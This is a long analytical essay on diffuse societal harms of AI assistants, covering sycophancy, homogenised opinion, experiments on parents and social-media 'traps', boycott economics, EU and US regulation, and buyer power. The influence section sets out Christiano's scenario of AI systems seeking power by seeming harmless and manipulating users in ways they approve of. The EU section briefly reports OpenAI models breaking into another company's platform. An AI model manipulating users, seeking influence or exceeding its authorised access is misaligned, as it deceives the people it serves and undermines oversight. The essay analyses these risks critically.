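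A company can also subtract points from answers that show a known fault. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but using it requires a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses a false belief. This is difficult but possible in principle, because the fault is in the answer itself. A system that scores one answer at a time can't penalize homogenization in the same way, because the loss of variety shows up only when many answers are compared. For example, a letter about a library closure can be good on its own and still closely resemble thousands of others.

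### Influence that people approve of

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes where this might lead. He gives the example of persuading a man named Bob to vote for Alice. Trial and error works well for that, because it is easy to see which messages win Bob over. It doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure success soon enough to learn from it. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task. Companies would get much better at improving whatever they can measure, and eventually they would do much of this through manipulation.

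He thinks people would fix such problems for a while by noticing them and choosing better measures. As systems grew more complicated, that work would depend on AI trained towards measurable goals. Meanwhile, people would be getting richer, and "there may not be any discrete point" at which everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano expects such a system to gain influence early on mostly by being useful and seeming harmless, perhaps by trying to make people feel happy. If it changed people's opinions in ways they approved of, its ratings would rise and its maker would gain customers. There would be no backlash, because users would see nothing wrong.

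The experiments support the claim that users' complaints are an unreliable sign of this kind of influence, whatever its source. None of them found a system with aims of its own. Ordinary training is enough to explain the flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured, and Williams-Ceci's team built the slant into their autocomplete themselves.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Sharma and colleagues summarize. As AI takes over work in the economy and culture, people become less necessary to both, and so less able to keep them in line with human values, even if no single system deceives anyone. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, suggest that the process could begin with people who work alongside assistants. Such teams could displace people who work alone if their work costs less, even if it fits human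 values less well. Exit and voice would weaken too, since both depend on companies and institutions needing the people who use them.

The best objection to these scenarios is that users have sometimes complained, as they did about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but that flattery was blatant. If companies remove the influence that users notice and keep whatever users like, the influence that remains will be the kind users notice least. Christiano similarly argues that favouring AI systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for systems that seek power.

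Users' approval isn't a sign of harm either. A good teacher changes people's minds in ways they are glad of, and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT talked many people out of mistaken beliefs about economics. Telling good influence from bad requires evidence other than the user's satisfaction. Williams-Ceci and colleagues could compare participants who wrote with autocomplete to those who wrote without it, but a person using an assistant at home can't make that comparison.

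## Whether people who know of a shared cost give up the product

Users can't easily tell how an assistant has affected their opinions, but researchers can tell people about a harm and then see whether they still want the product. If users fail to punish AI companies mainly because they don't know about a harm, those who learn of it should be willing to pay less.

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues tested whether people who know of a shared harm give up the product that causes it. The participants were 993 American parents of teenagers, and the harm was to children's learning.

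### How the researchers got honest prices

Each parent stated the most they would pay for a three-month subscription to the premium version of Claude, worth $60, for their teenager's education. People often misstate such figures, perhaps because they hope for a bargain or want to look like generous parents. The researchers therefore used a method that rewards honesty, in which a computer picks a random sum of money. Parents whose figure is higher get the subscription, and the others get the money.

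A parent's figure determines whether she gets the subscription or the cash, but it doesn't change the value of either. Suppose the subscription is worth $25 to her. If she says $40 and the computer picks $30, she gets the subscription when she could have had $30. If she says $10 and the computer picks $15, she gets $15 when she could have had the subscription. No other answer ever does better than $25.

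Only one participant in 100 received a prize under this method, so participants had little to lose on average by answering carelessly. The method is also hard to follow. Half of the people who reached a question about how it worked got the answer wrong, and the researchers excluded them.

Parents stated how much they would pay if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers promised to apply the answer for whichever case came closest to the real share. Willingness to pay rose by more than 60%, from roughly $17 in the 20% case to roughly $28 in the 80% case.

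Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether parents had taken popularity as a sign of quality. They told some of another 674 parents that about 40% of teenagers in their state used AI, and told the rest that about 80% did. The two groups rated Claude's quality similarly and were about equally likely to want AI kept away from students, so fear of a child falling behind explains the first result better than perceived quality does.

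### What the warning changed

All the parents in the main experiment read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they are using it. About half also read a warning that high school students in a field experiment who had used GPT for a semester scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when later tested without it.

Parents who read the warning went from expecting AI to improve students' thinking to expecting it to do damage. They were also more likely to prefer that no student be allowed to use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents). But the warning hardly changed what they would pay. A second experiment, with 999 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada, left out the sentence about benefits.

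| What all parents read first | Average payment without the warning | Average payment with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps with writing and language | $22.88 | $22.52 |
| Nothing about benefits | $22.49 | $18.27 |

In the second experiment, the warning cut willingness to pay by almost a fifth, so evidence of harm can reduce demand. The fall was about $6 when 80% of teenagers used AI and $2 when 20% did, the opposite of what we would expect if rivalry makes parents ignore risks. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that parents think less about falling behind when nobody has just reminded them of AI's benefits. Most parents hear about the benefits from advertisements, teachers or their own children, so the first experiment is probably closer to ordinary life.

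Of the 993 parents in the main experiment, 458 said they would prefer that no student use AI but also let their own teenager use it. When asked why, they most often cited social pressure, though only a fifth of the answers were of this kind. One parent wrote, "I don't want them to fall behind their peers." Others said that they limited or supervised the use, allowed it only outside schoolwork, or couldn't control it. Parents who supervise are being consistent, because the warning was about unrestricted use.

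This harm differs from a diffuse one in two ways. The parents' own children would lose the skills, so the parents had a selfish reason to pay less. Someone whose assistant slightly narrows public debate has almost no such reason, and might respond even less to a warning. But a parent who refuses AI may put her child at a disadvantage in class. The woman with the library letter doesn't fall behind her neighbours by writing it herself, so she would lose less by giving up the assistant.

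### Paying for everyone to leave TikTok

Many of these parents were paying for something they wished nobody had. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, and they measured it in dollars among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

The researchers first asked each student how much they would have to be paid to give up the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Then they described a larger study in which all participating students at the same university would deactivate their accounts. They asked how much the student would have to be paid to leave after the others had also been asked to. They also asked whether the student, if picked to decide for everyone, would have all of them leave, and how much money that choice was worth.

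The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for their loss, so that a student who chose to shut everyone out of the platform would not be hurting them and would have less reason to let sympathy affect the answer. If the chosen student went back to the platform early, the whole study would stop and that student would get nothing.

| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
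|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave after the others have been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Payment needed for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

A negative payment means that users would give up money to make it happen. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to go. The two figures fit together because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives:

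payment to leave alone = value of TikTok's existence − value of being left out

The students' answers give 55 = −24 − (−79). On average, being the only person without TikTok was $79 worse for them than being on a campus where nobody in the study had it. Most of the $55 was the value of avoiding exclusion, although economists usually treat such a figure as the benefit a product brings to its users.

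Students without TikTok would have paid even more, $65 on average, to get everyone else off it. Including them raises the average payment for a campus without TikTok from $24 to $43 (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*).

To test whether a general dislike of phones or technology companies explained the pattern, the researchers put the same questions to users of map apps such as Google Maps, which shouldn't make non-users feel excluded. Those users wanted to be paid to give up the apps even if everyone else gave them up too. When the researchers asked people why they still used a platform they wished didn't exist, 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users mentioned fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction, so exclusion isn't the whole explanation.

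The evidence that traps exist is stronger than the evidence for their size. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who love a platform were probably more likely to refuse. The mass departure never happened, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to join. Participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of that at 45%. When asked a simpler question, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, well below the 60% in the table, while 57% of Instagram users said the same of Instagram, somewhat above the table's figure for that platform. A month's break on one campus may appeal to people who wouldn't want to lose TikTok for good.

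The second row of the table shows why an agreement to quit together wouldn't enforce itself. Even after the other students had been asked to leave, the average TikTok user wanted $39 to stay away, so each student would be tempted to return. Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma for this reason, and leave open whether any means of coordination could keep people off the platforms after a break.

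### Whether AI assistants set the same trap

The assistant in the first worked example meets the formal definition of a product market trap, because a user would have to be paid $10 a month to give it up alone but would pay $5 for everyone to give it up.

AI assistants keep their users for a different reason than social media does, though. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) point out in an early draft of their paper that a social media trap harms non-users, who can escape the harm only by joining. An ordinary externality, such as pollution, hurts users and non-users alike. Damage to public debate or to trust in the courts is an ordinary externality. Using ChatGPT doesn't protect anyone from it, so people keep using the assistant only because it is useful to them.

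This should make assistants easier to leave than TikTok. A student who quits TikTok alone loses videos, gossip and a place in the group, while someone who quits an assistant mostly loses convenience. But it also makes the harm easier to overlook. The students knew how it felt to be left out and could put a price on it. A person who has never noticed that letters to MPs are becoming more alike might say that a world without assistants would simply be less convenient, even though she could be in a trap by the economists' definition.

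Some uses of assistants do involve competition. An applicant who writes her own cover letter competes with applicants who submit polished ones, and a student who does her own coursework may get a lower mark than a classmate who doesn't. The same could happen with the library letter if an MP's staff got used to tidy, well-organized letters and began to take plainer ones less seriously. In these cases people would have the parents' reason to keep using the product, as well as its convenience.

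Nobody appears to have run the TikTok test on an AI assistant. The closest evidence is about a different shared cost, electricity use. In a survey of 77 users in *From Perception to Action* (2026), 45% said that information about energy use would influence how they used AI, but only 30% supported energy-based limits on use, and slightly more opposed them. These users were more willing to say they would change their own behavior than to accept a limit, unlike the parents, who wanted a ban but kept buying. The sample is very small, and respondents gave up nothing by saying they would use AI differently.

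### How other buyers offset one person's restraint

Many people give things up for strangers, for example by flying less or buying fair-trade coffee. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) examines how much good this does when other people are buying from the same market.

In their model, a consumer chooses how much to buy by weighing three things:

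satisfaction = enjoyment of the product − what she pays − *k* × the harm she adds

Here *k* is how much she cares about the harm. If she buys less, the price falls very slightly, and other people buy slightly more. Economists usually ignore this effect because one buyer's influence on a price is so small. But the number of people who respond to the lower price is very large, and the two cancel out. The share of her reduction that lasts is

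*S* ÷ (*S* + *D*)

*S* is how much producers cut their output when the price falls by a given amount, and *D* is how much more other buyers take.

Suppose a market has a million producers and a million other buyers, and each would respond to a one-dollar fall in price by making one unit less or buying one unit more. If one person buys one unit less, the price falls by 0.00005 cents. Each of the other buyers then buys an extra half-millionth of a unit, which nobody would notice, but together they buy an extra half a unit, so production falls by only half of what the person gave up.

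For an AI assistant, the offset has the same effect as newcomers replacing some of the users who leave. It raises the weight a user must give to strangers' interests before leaving makes sense. A weight of 1 means caring about a stranger's dollar as much as one's own.

| Share of the reduction that lasts | Harm avoided by one departure | Weight on strangers needed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15.00 | 0.67 |
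| 67% | $10.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | $7.50 | 1.33 |

If less than two-thirds of the reduction lasts, even a perfectly impartial user will keep the assistant, although everyone would be better off if all users gave it up. Kaufmann and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, consumers still buy too much even when they care about the harm exactly as much as society should.

The offset is small when producers can easily change their output or when the price doesn't move. This is often the case with AI assistants. A company can add or lose a subscriber at the same monthly price, and it can't lower the price of a free version. Some offset is still possible at a fixed price, because companies review their prices from time to time, and one more departure slightly raises the chance of a discount. The offset would also be larger if the company passed the freed computing capacity on to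 other users. For most users most of the time, leaving probably reduces total use by nearly as much as they had been using.

Switching to a cleaner product can be even less effective than buying less. The supply of second-hand clothes, for example, is more or less fixed, so someone who buys a used coat to spare the environment leaves one fewer for the next shopper, who buys a new one. In the model, the switch achieves nothing if the two products are otherwise interchangeable and everyone else buys the cheaper one. This could happen with the careful assistant imagined earlier, but only if the company that made it had to turn customers away. The problem also doesn't arise in a model of consumer boycotts by Broccardo and colleagues, which Kaufmann and colleagues discuss, because the extra cost of clean production sets the price difference.

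### Why people join a boycott

Kaufmann and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 American consumers about their beliefs and motives. They asked how the world's total consumption of a product would change if the respondent used less of it, such as 200 gallons less fuel a year. On average across eight products, 54% thought the total would fall by the same amount, 38% thought it would fall by less or not at all, and most of the rest thought it would fall by more. Most of the 38% expected no effect. Some of them said that others would use what they saved, but more said they were too small to matter.

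Most people overestimate their influence, and this mistake may be useful because it leads them to consume less. In a market with only one product, that brings consumption closer to the best level. People who think they have no influence are usually wrong too, since part of a reduction in consumption nearly always lasts.

The survey then tested whether people care about the total harm or about their own part in it. Respondents said what they would pay to reduce their own contribution to carbon emissions, unrecyclable waste, animal suffering or low wages. The reduction lowered the world total in one version but not in the other.

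| What respondents would pay for | Share |
|---|---|
| A reduction only if it lowers the total | 50% |
| Both, and equally | 19% |
| Neither | 14% |

Most of the others would pay something in both cases but more for a reduction that worked. About seven in ten of those willing to pay gave only reasons to do with consequences. The sums were sizeable, with a median of $50 to prevent a ton of carbon emissions, but nobody had to pay.

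These answers suggest that boycott organizers need to convince people that the boycott will succeed. Half of the public might join if convinced, and about a fifth might join regardless. The QuitGPT organizers therefore had good reason to publicize how many people had signed up. Arguments from principle were more common for animal suffering and waste (16% each) than for carbon emissions (7%). Kaufmann and colleagues think that may be because people come into closer contact with animal suffering and waste. An assistant's effect on public debate is at least as remote as carbon emissions, so few people are likely to give up an assistant on principle alone.

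A boycott also has an advantage over quietly using less. If the company cuts its price and wins new customers, total use may hardly fall, but the company still earns less. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this offset may not apply when a powerful company spends its profits on something harmful, and that it might even reverse when customers can influence the company's later decisions. The people who joined QuitGPT were in that kind of position, since they wanted OpenAI to change course and cared little about reducing chatbot use overall.

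### Punishing the user instead of the company

People will also pay to punish someone for using AI, but that person may be another user. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first had people count emojis in five pictures for a bonus of £1. Some could press a button to see the correct answer from Google's Gemini. The researchers then gave 491 people in Britain 40 pence each and let them spend it on destroying other people's bonuses, with each penny spent destroying five pence.

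All the possible targets had earned the full bonus, so they differed only in how they had earned it. Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of someone who hadn't used the model and 36% of the bonus of someone who had used it for every picture, with the amount rising steadily in between. When the target had used the model for every picture, the average participant gave up about seven pence and gained nothing in return.

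The stakes were small, and participants judged 13 cases in a row that differed mainly in the use of AI, which must have drawn attention to it. The pattern still held in the first group of cases alone. The result is good evidence that some people will bear a cost to express disapproval of AI use.

Niszczota and Grützner interpret the punishment as a response to unearned reward, and found that it was associated with judging the user lazy and incompetent. Participants were probably not reacting to a shared harm, since counting emojis with a chatbot doesn't damage public debate or trust in institutions. They had no way to punish Google, so the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred to.

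Disapproval of users could still reduce a diffuse harm by making assistants less attractive. In the worked example, a user who expected to lose respect or goodwill worth more than $10 a month to her would quit, regardless of how much she cared about strangers. But colleagues and neighbours would have to know that she used an assistant, and the MP who reads the library letter usually can't tell. The easiest way for users to respond to disapproval is to hide their use. Participants seem to have expected this, because they destroyed slightly more of the bonus of people who only said they hadn't used the model than of people they could see hadn't used it.

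The pressure may also fade over time because more people are using language models regularly. Participants who were regular users increased their punishment less as the other person relied more on the model.

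## What can act when individual users do not

In the worked example, everyone would gain $5 a month if nobody used the assistant, but no one gains by quitting alone. A rule that binds everyone would solve this. A campaign group, an AI company or a very large customer might too, because each can act for many people at once. They can act before any user feels harmed, but they still have to find out that the harm exists and have some way to stop it.

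### European rules

Two European Union laws cover harm to society. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their effects on civic discourse and elections.

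| Rule | What companies must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | Assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most advanced models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Code of practice under the AI Act | Always assess "harmful manipulation", among other risks | Voluntary |
| Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections | ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 |

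The AI Act's definition of systemic risk seems wide enough to include homogenization, but the words "high-impact capabilities" refer to what the most advanced models can do. A much older model could have written the library letter. The harm comes from how many people use such models, so a company could argue that homogenization isn't a systemic risk under the Act.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for companies to comply. Companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. That might cover a company that deliberately built a slanted autocomplete like the one Williams-Ceci's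 team tested, but it hardly fits an assistant that writes similar letters for a million people who asked for help.

The code's longer list of risks includes harm to democratic processes, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Companies decide for themselves which risks on this list their models pose.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, fine companies and have a model taken off the market, as the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But it can act only on problems it knows about, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into another AI company's platform. The office is unlikely to notice a slow change in public debate if it learns of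 a break-in this way.

Anyone can now report a suspected breach to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That partly answers Smuha's objection that European law relies on injured individuals, but it doesn't cover harms that involve no breach.

The Act's transparency rules may be more useful. They require chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, which ChatGPT users already know. But they also require AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks, which could let an MP's office count the AI-written letters it receives. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. 高 reports that, as of August, OpenAI had extended its marking to audio but not yet to text. A mark in text might not survive much rewriting.

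### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes how far it covers ordinary chat as unclear, although OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which could include chat. The man who asks ChatGPT what the council did is probably using search. The law protects media pluralism, so OpenAI should have to consider whether its summaries reduce his newspaper's readership.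 The woman who asks for a letter may never trigger a search, so it is much less certain that the designation covers her case.

The law also lets approved outside researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites. From January, researchers should be able to ask similar questions about ChatGPT.

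The Commission can regulate some other assistants through the platforms that contain them. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But those images had identifiable victims, which a loss of variety in public debate does not.

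### What falls between the laws

Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade board, argued in April 2026 that these laws still don't cover cumulative harm. In its view, the AI Act mainly regulates technical risk, and the Digital Services Act deals well with content but poorly with effects on how people think. The EU's narrower rules on political advertising also don't apply to other kinds of influence, and its law on unfair commercial practices protects people's decisions as buyers but not as voters.

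ChatGPT's designation four months later weakens the argument somewhat, since OpenAI must now look for harm to civic discourse even if no user has complained. But Kommerskollegium also points out that such effects are hard to attribute to any one company, and the designation doesn't change that. Suppose four assistants each draft 15% of the letters that MPs receive. Even a careful risk assessment by each company could miss the problem, because it would show that 85% of the letters came from elsewhere, although the four assistants together drafted 60% of them.

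The board wants regulators to spell out what influence on behaviour means under the Digital Services Act, and to have more data and staff. It doesn't propose a new law. This approach seems proportionate to the evidence, which the board admits is still disputed for effects such as filter bubbles. Staffing is a constraint. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission which national body would be its contact for the AI Act.

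### Suing on behalf of everyone

In the United States, advocacy groups have asked a court to impose limits on AI companies that Congress has not imposed. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, seeking an order to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Advocacy groups get around Olson's free-rider problem by paying staff to act on everyone's behalf, but they still depend on donations.

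California law makes such a case possible under certain conditions. Since 2004, a group suing under the state's unfair competition law has had to show a loss of its own and can't rely on its members' losses, as Justice Evans explains in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023). That rule would defeat most claims about diffuse harm. But the court also held that a group's spending to counter a practice can count as its loss, if the practice threatens a mission the group already had and the money wasn't spent on the lawsuit (At the Lectern's *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023) summarizes the test). A charity that had long taught people to read the news critically, and had to spend more on that work because of AI assistants, might qualify.

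A lawsuit over AI help with letters to politicians would be harder to prove than one over catastrophic risk. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which is about catastrophe, lists cyberattacks by AI agents and quotes AI companies' predictions, including Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. No executive has said anything comparable about letters to politicians, and helping people write them isn't obviously unlawful or unfair.

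The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Public nuisance is the closest concept in traditional law to a diffuse harm, because it concerns damage to something a whole community shares, such as a river or a road. A court would still need evidence that these companies caused the damage. No judge had ruled on any part of the case when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

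A lawsuit can change a company's behavior before a court rules. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety and later asked the judge to bar new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told Reuters it had paused training its most capable models after the filing. A state attorney general has an advantage over a charity because taxpayers already fund the office to act for the public.

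### Elections

Voting suits a shared harm better than a boycott does, because a legal limit on assistants would apply to everyone. A voter can support the limit even if she is unwilling to give up her own assistant alone. Many of the parents who paid for Claude but preferred a ban were in that position.

But voters must first know that something is wrong. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties in the November 2026 elections campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. People can notice all of these for themselves, but they are much less likely to ask a candidate whether opinions are becoming less varied.

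The elections showed that organized money doesn't always win. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour stricter safety rules did well, though it found little sign that AI decided many races. Democrats won control of Congress, and Swenson expects that this may end Congress's reluctance to regulate AI. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. A law about chatbots and children could help with diffuse harms by accident, for example if it made companies share data with researchers.

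### What AI companies promise

AI companies know more than any regulator about how people use assistants. Anthropic was able to use Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations because it had access to them. It could use the same method to check whether the letters Claude drafts are becoming more alike.

Anthropic at least acknowledges the problem in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It asks Claude to be careful about its influence on society, because nudging so many people towards its own views could have a far larger effect than one person doing the same. It also wants Claude to help people reason well and to avoid encouraging them to depend too much on AI or to hold the same views.

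OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, focuses more on deliberate misuse. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI rules out large-scale manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, and tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own. It also bars political persuasion that exploits the traits of a particular person or group, but allows persuasive writing for a general audience.

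The library letter breaks none of these rules. Even a model that followed Anthropic's instruction perfectly couldn't detect that its draft resembled thousands of others. It could still help by asking the woman why the library matters to her before it writes anything. She might find the question a nuisance, and a rival assistant could write the letter without asking.

Outsiders can check part of this by putting political questions to Claude or ChatGPT and looking for a slant, much as Gürdal and Torul did with economics. But they can't see what millions of people ask or how those people use the answers, which is where a diffuse harm would show up. Access under the Digital Services Act should help with ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's designation doesn't cover Claude. These documents also don't bind the companies as a law would, since each company can rewrite its own.

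Competing AI companies could agree to take the same precautions so that none is at a disadvantage, but antitrust law makes such agreements risky. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which may have harmed their paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The allegation is unproven, but subscribers could make a similar complaint if the companies agreed that every assistant would send readers to newspapers instead of summarizing them. They would be right that the product had become less convenient. A law that required the same thing of every company would avoid the antitrust risk.

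### Governments and schools as customers

A large buyer has a stronger selfish reason to avoid the harm than a single user does, because more of the harm falls on people the buyer is responsible for. The table uses the invented figures from earlier, in which giving up the standard assistant costs $10 per user and avoids $15 of harm, while switching to the careful one costs $2 and avoids $12.

| Buyer | Its share of the 100 million people | Harm its people avoid for each account it closes | Harm its people avoid for each account it switches |
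|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 1 person | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| School district | 100,000 people | $0.015 | $0.012 |
| National government | 40 million people | $6.00 | $4.80 |

The government wouldn't give up the assistant, since $6 is less than $10, but it would switch to the careful one. Any buyer responsible for more than a sixth of the people affected would do the same. A school district looks like a big customer, but it is responsible for far too few of those people. Districts would have to buy together or follow a government standard.

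Large buyers can also find out more than individual users can. A ministry could ask several assistants to write the same thousand letters and compare the results before signing a contract. It could then require the supplier to link to original sources or share data with researchers.

It is doubtful that institutional buyers would demand variety from AI models. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues agree that companies need models with original ideas to sell them for scientific research. But they expect little market pressure for variety in government communications, legal work, finance and healthcare, where customers like consistent and cautious wording. Buyers in these fields may therefore pay for uniform output, even though they have the best reason to protect variety.

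Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want procurement standards that spread purchases across several AI companies. This would make a government less dependent on one supplier, but it would restore only some of the lost variety in answers, because different companies' models respond so similarly. It also wouldn't stop people from overwhelming a public body with requests. After the 2020 election, activists swamped officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, with records requests, and AI makes it much easier to produce requests on that scale. An office can use AI to sort its post, but then any bias in the sorting affects who gets a hearing.

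Governments also use their buying power for their own ends, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. In July 2025, President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Companies that wanted federal business then had good reason to worry about what officials would consider neutral.

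### Could a regulator narrow opinion?

Trump's order illustrates the main objection to regulating effects on opinion. A regulator would need some idea of what a healthy debate looks like, and could impose it on every assistant at once. In 1961, an official in charge of balance on American television might well have approved of CBS's dismissal of Howard K. Smith.

Fines for distorting public debate could make assistants' answers more uniform, even without any censorship. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how training for safety and helpfulness already pushes models towards answers that seem uncontroversial, which makes the answers less varied. A company that feared a fine would probably train harder in that direction, and its assistant might avoid offending regulators by giving everyone the same cautious answers.

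Kommerskollegium points out that governments assess medicines, food additives and financial products before sale without stopping innovation. This comparison addresses concerns about cost better than concerns about freedom of opinion, because doctors broadly agree on what it means for a patient to get worse, but citizens have no such agreement about public debate.

Public bodies can measure an assistant's effects and publish the results without telling any company what its assistant should say. They could report how similar different assistants' answers are, how often each admits uncertainty on questions that divide experts, and how many users go on to the original source. None of this requires a public body to take a position on housing or the death penalty. The Digital Services Act goes somewhat further by also requiring a company to reduce the risks it finds, but it lets the company propose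 the remedy. That leaves more room for different approaches than a rule about content would, though a cautious company may still make its assistant's answers bland.

Companies would learn to improve whatever figures the regulator published. If the regulator measured similarity between texts, an assistant could score better by calling time a stream instead of a river, without offering anyone a new idea. So the regulator would need several measures, and people to read some of the answers.

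Publishing scores also has no effect unless somebody acts on them. Most users probably wouldn't, judging by how little the warning about lost skills changed what parents paid when they had also read about AI's benefits. But a ministry choosing a supplier might, as might a journalist or a rival company with a better score.

The most important measurements would be of people rather than models. Detecting a modest convergence of opinion would take very large surveys repeated over several years, which a national statistics office could pay for but no user or small charity could. If AI companies also released new features in some regions before others, researchers could compare the two groups, as they did when Change.org introduced its writing tool. The companies already have records of who received which feature and when.
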